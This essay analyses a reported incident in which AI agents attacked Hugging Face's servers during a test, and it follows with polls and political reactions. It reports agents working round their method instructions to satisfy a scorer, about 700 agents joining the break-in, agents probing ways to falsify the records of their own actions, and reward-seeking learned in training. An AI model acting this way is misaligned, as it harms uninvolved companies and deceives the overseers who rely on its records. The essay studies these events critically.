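AI researchers have long told a story about a system that is asked to make as many paper clips as possible and, without any ill will toward people, decides to use every human being as raw material. Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT, told De Vynck and colleagues that the story was "directionally correct". He thinks the danger is probably people's failure to anticipate how a powerful system will interpret their requests, rather than a model "turning evil".

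A system with a goal will look for ways to reach it. For many goals, it helps to have more information, computing power and access to machines, whoever they belong to. A more capable system will find more ways to get these things, including some that its designers never thought to forbid, so it can do more harm without any ill will. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* applies this reasoning to future models, which could cause a catastrophe if they pursue goals with determination but do not fully share human interests.

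The Hugging Face incident supports the argument, but imperfectly. The paper clip story is about a harmless request, whereas it is unsurprising that a model asked to hack could do damage. The incident is better evidence for the step about access, because the models attacked Hugging Face's servers only to find clues about how to pass a test.

Even if malice isn't necessary, there is a good argument for describing AI systems in terms of what they want. It draws on Dennett's intentional stance and holds that a description in terms of goals and deceit is justified if it predicts what the system will do. The incident allows a comparison of three such descriptions.

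On the first day, OpenAI described its models as looking for solutions to the test. That does not fully explain their behavior, because most of the agents on the message board already had the correct answer to their task, some of them for days, and carried on. They believed the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the permitted way. A model whose goal is to satisfy the scorer would behave like this, but one that simply follows instructions would not, because its instructions ruled out other methods from the start. OpenAI later found that the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve any scores.

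Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, could give future models the same goal. A model that learns to seek the reward itself might do well in many settings, because every setting has a reward. It is uncertain whether this happened to OpenAI's models, but it would fit what the company reported. Complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and the training had reinforced them.

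Talk of deceit also has a practical use, because an investigator who expects an agent to trick its scorer will check whether it has altered the records of its own actions. Wijk and colleagues checked, and found that at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small tests of a way to falsify those records.

### When attributing intent is a mistake

Attributing an intention to a model is a mistake when it leads people to expect the wrong behaviour. Thinking that the models wanted a passing score helps people predict their behaviour, but thinking that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face leads people to wrongly expect damage for its own sake and an attack that continues when there is nothing left to gain.

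It would also lead people to watch for the wrong signs. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Someone looking for hostility would have found a lot of cooperation instead. Myers and Everett's experiments suggest that people tend to expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. A polite and helpful manner could add to that confidence.

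Intent can also be the wrong explanation when a model has misunderstood its situation. If a model attacks a real company because someone told it the company was imaginary, the obvious remedy is to tell it the truth and close the connection. That won't help if the model already knows the company is real, and the developer then has to change how it trains or contains the model. Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.7, doesn't fit neatly into either category. It recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and kept going, in two of them after deciding that the real company must be part of the exercise.

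The agents also behaved differently from one another, which headlines about "the models" obscure. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI quotes one that refused because the others' conduct was "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the others from copying private data. Most of these agents were copies of the same model, so the differences in their behavior must have come from their circumstances, such as their tasks and what they had read. Calling the model malicious therefore can't explain why some copies joined the attack and others didn't.

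The opposite error is to deny that the models have any goals. A company that thinks its models only do what they are told may respond by writing clearer instructions. That would probably have helped in Anthropic's case, but OpenAI's models had clear instructions about method and spent days looking for ways around them.

### Polls before and after July 2026

The available polling figures show little change in support for regulation after 21 July. They might show a rise if news of rogue models made people see AI as malicious and this increased their support for regulation.

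The closest comparison of opinion before and after the disclosure is between two Economist/YouGov polls of Americans. Around the start of June, three-quarters of respondents thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). Between 25 and 27 July, days after the disclosure, 73 per cent said they did not trust AI to make such decisions (YouGov, 2026). The wording may not have been identical, and the margin of error was about 3 percentage points.

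Large majorities of Americans already wanted AI oversight before the disclosure, so support for regulation had little room to grow. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published eight days before the disclosure, found that 89 per cent of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the slightly lower September figure is not evidence that support fell.

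Views on the pace of development also look stable in the months after the disclosure. In YouGov's July poll, 63 per cent said that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports 64 per cent in October. A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

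Anger about AI did grow, but over a longer period. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Much else happened over that time, including disputes over data centres and jobs. In the October poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

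The Quinnipiac poll came closest to the subject of malice. It found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The malice they had in mind was mainly human, as in Banks's interviews, where most participants attributed AI's bad behaviour to the people who use it.

None of these results shows whether people thought the models meant harm, so they don't test whether perceived malice leads people to support regulation. The Corion experiments didn't test this either. Pollsters could ask people whether they think the models broke in because of a fault, a wish to pass the test or a wish to do damage, and then compare support for specific laws between people who gave different answers. Even then, people who already wanted regulation might choose the most alarming answer.

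### Political responses

Politicians directed their demands at the companies. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and ordered it to keep its records of the incidents. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify. "Those CEOs need to answer to the American people," he said. The language of rogue models did not keep these officials from blaming the companies, though they had political and legal reasons to pursue a party that can answer and pay.

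Holding OpenAI responsible could still be difficult under any law that requires intent. Nobody at the company seems to have wanted the break-in, and the model's intentions wouldn't count because it is not a legal person. If the law instead made developers liable for the harm their models cause, a company in Hugging Face's position would probably not have to show that any person or model had meant to attack it.

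Some lawmakers used the incident to call for new rules. De Vynck and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored a major AI bill, called it a "preview of the catastrophic risk" that AI can pose without federal standards. In the words they quote, she did not discuss what the models had wanted.
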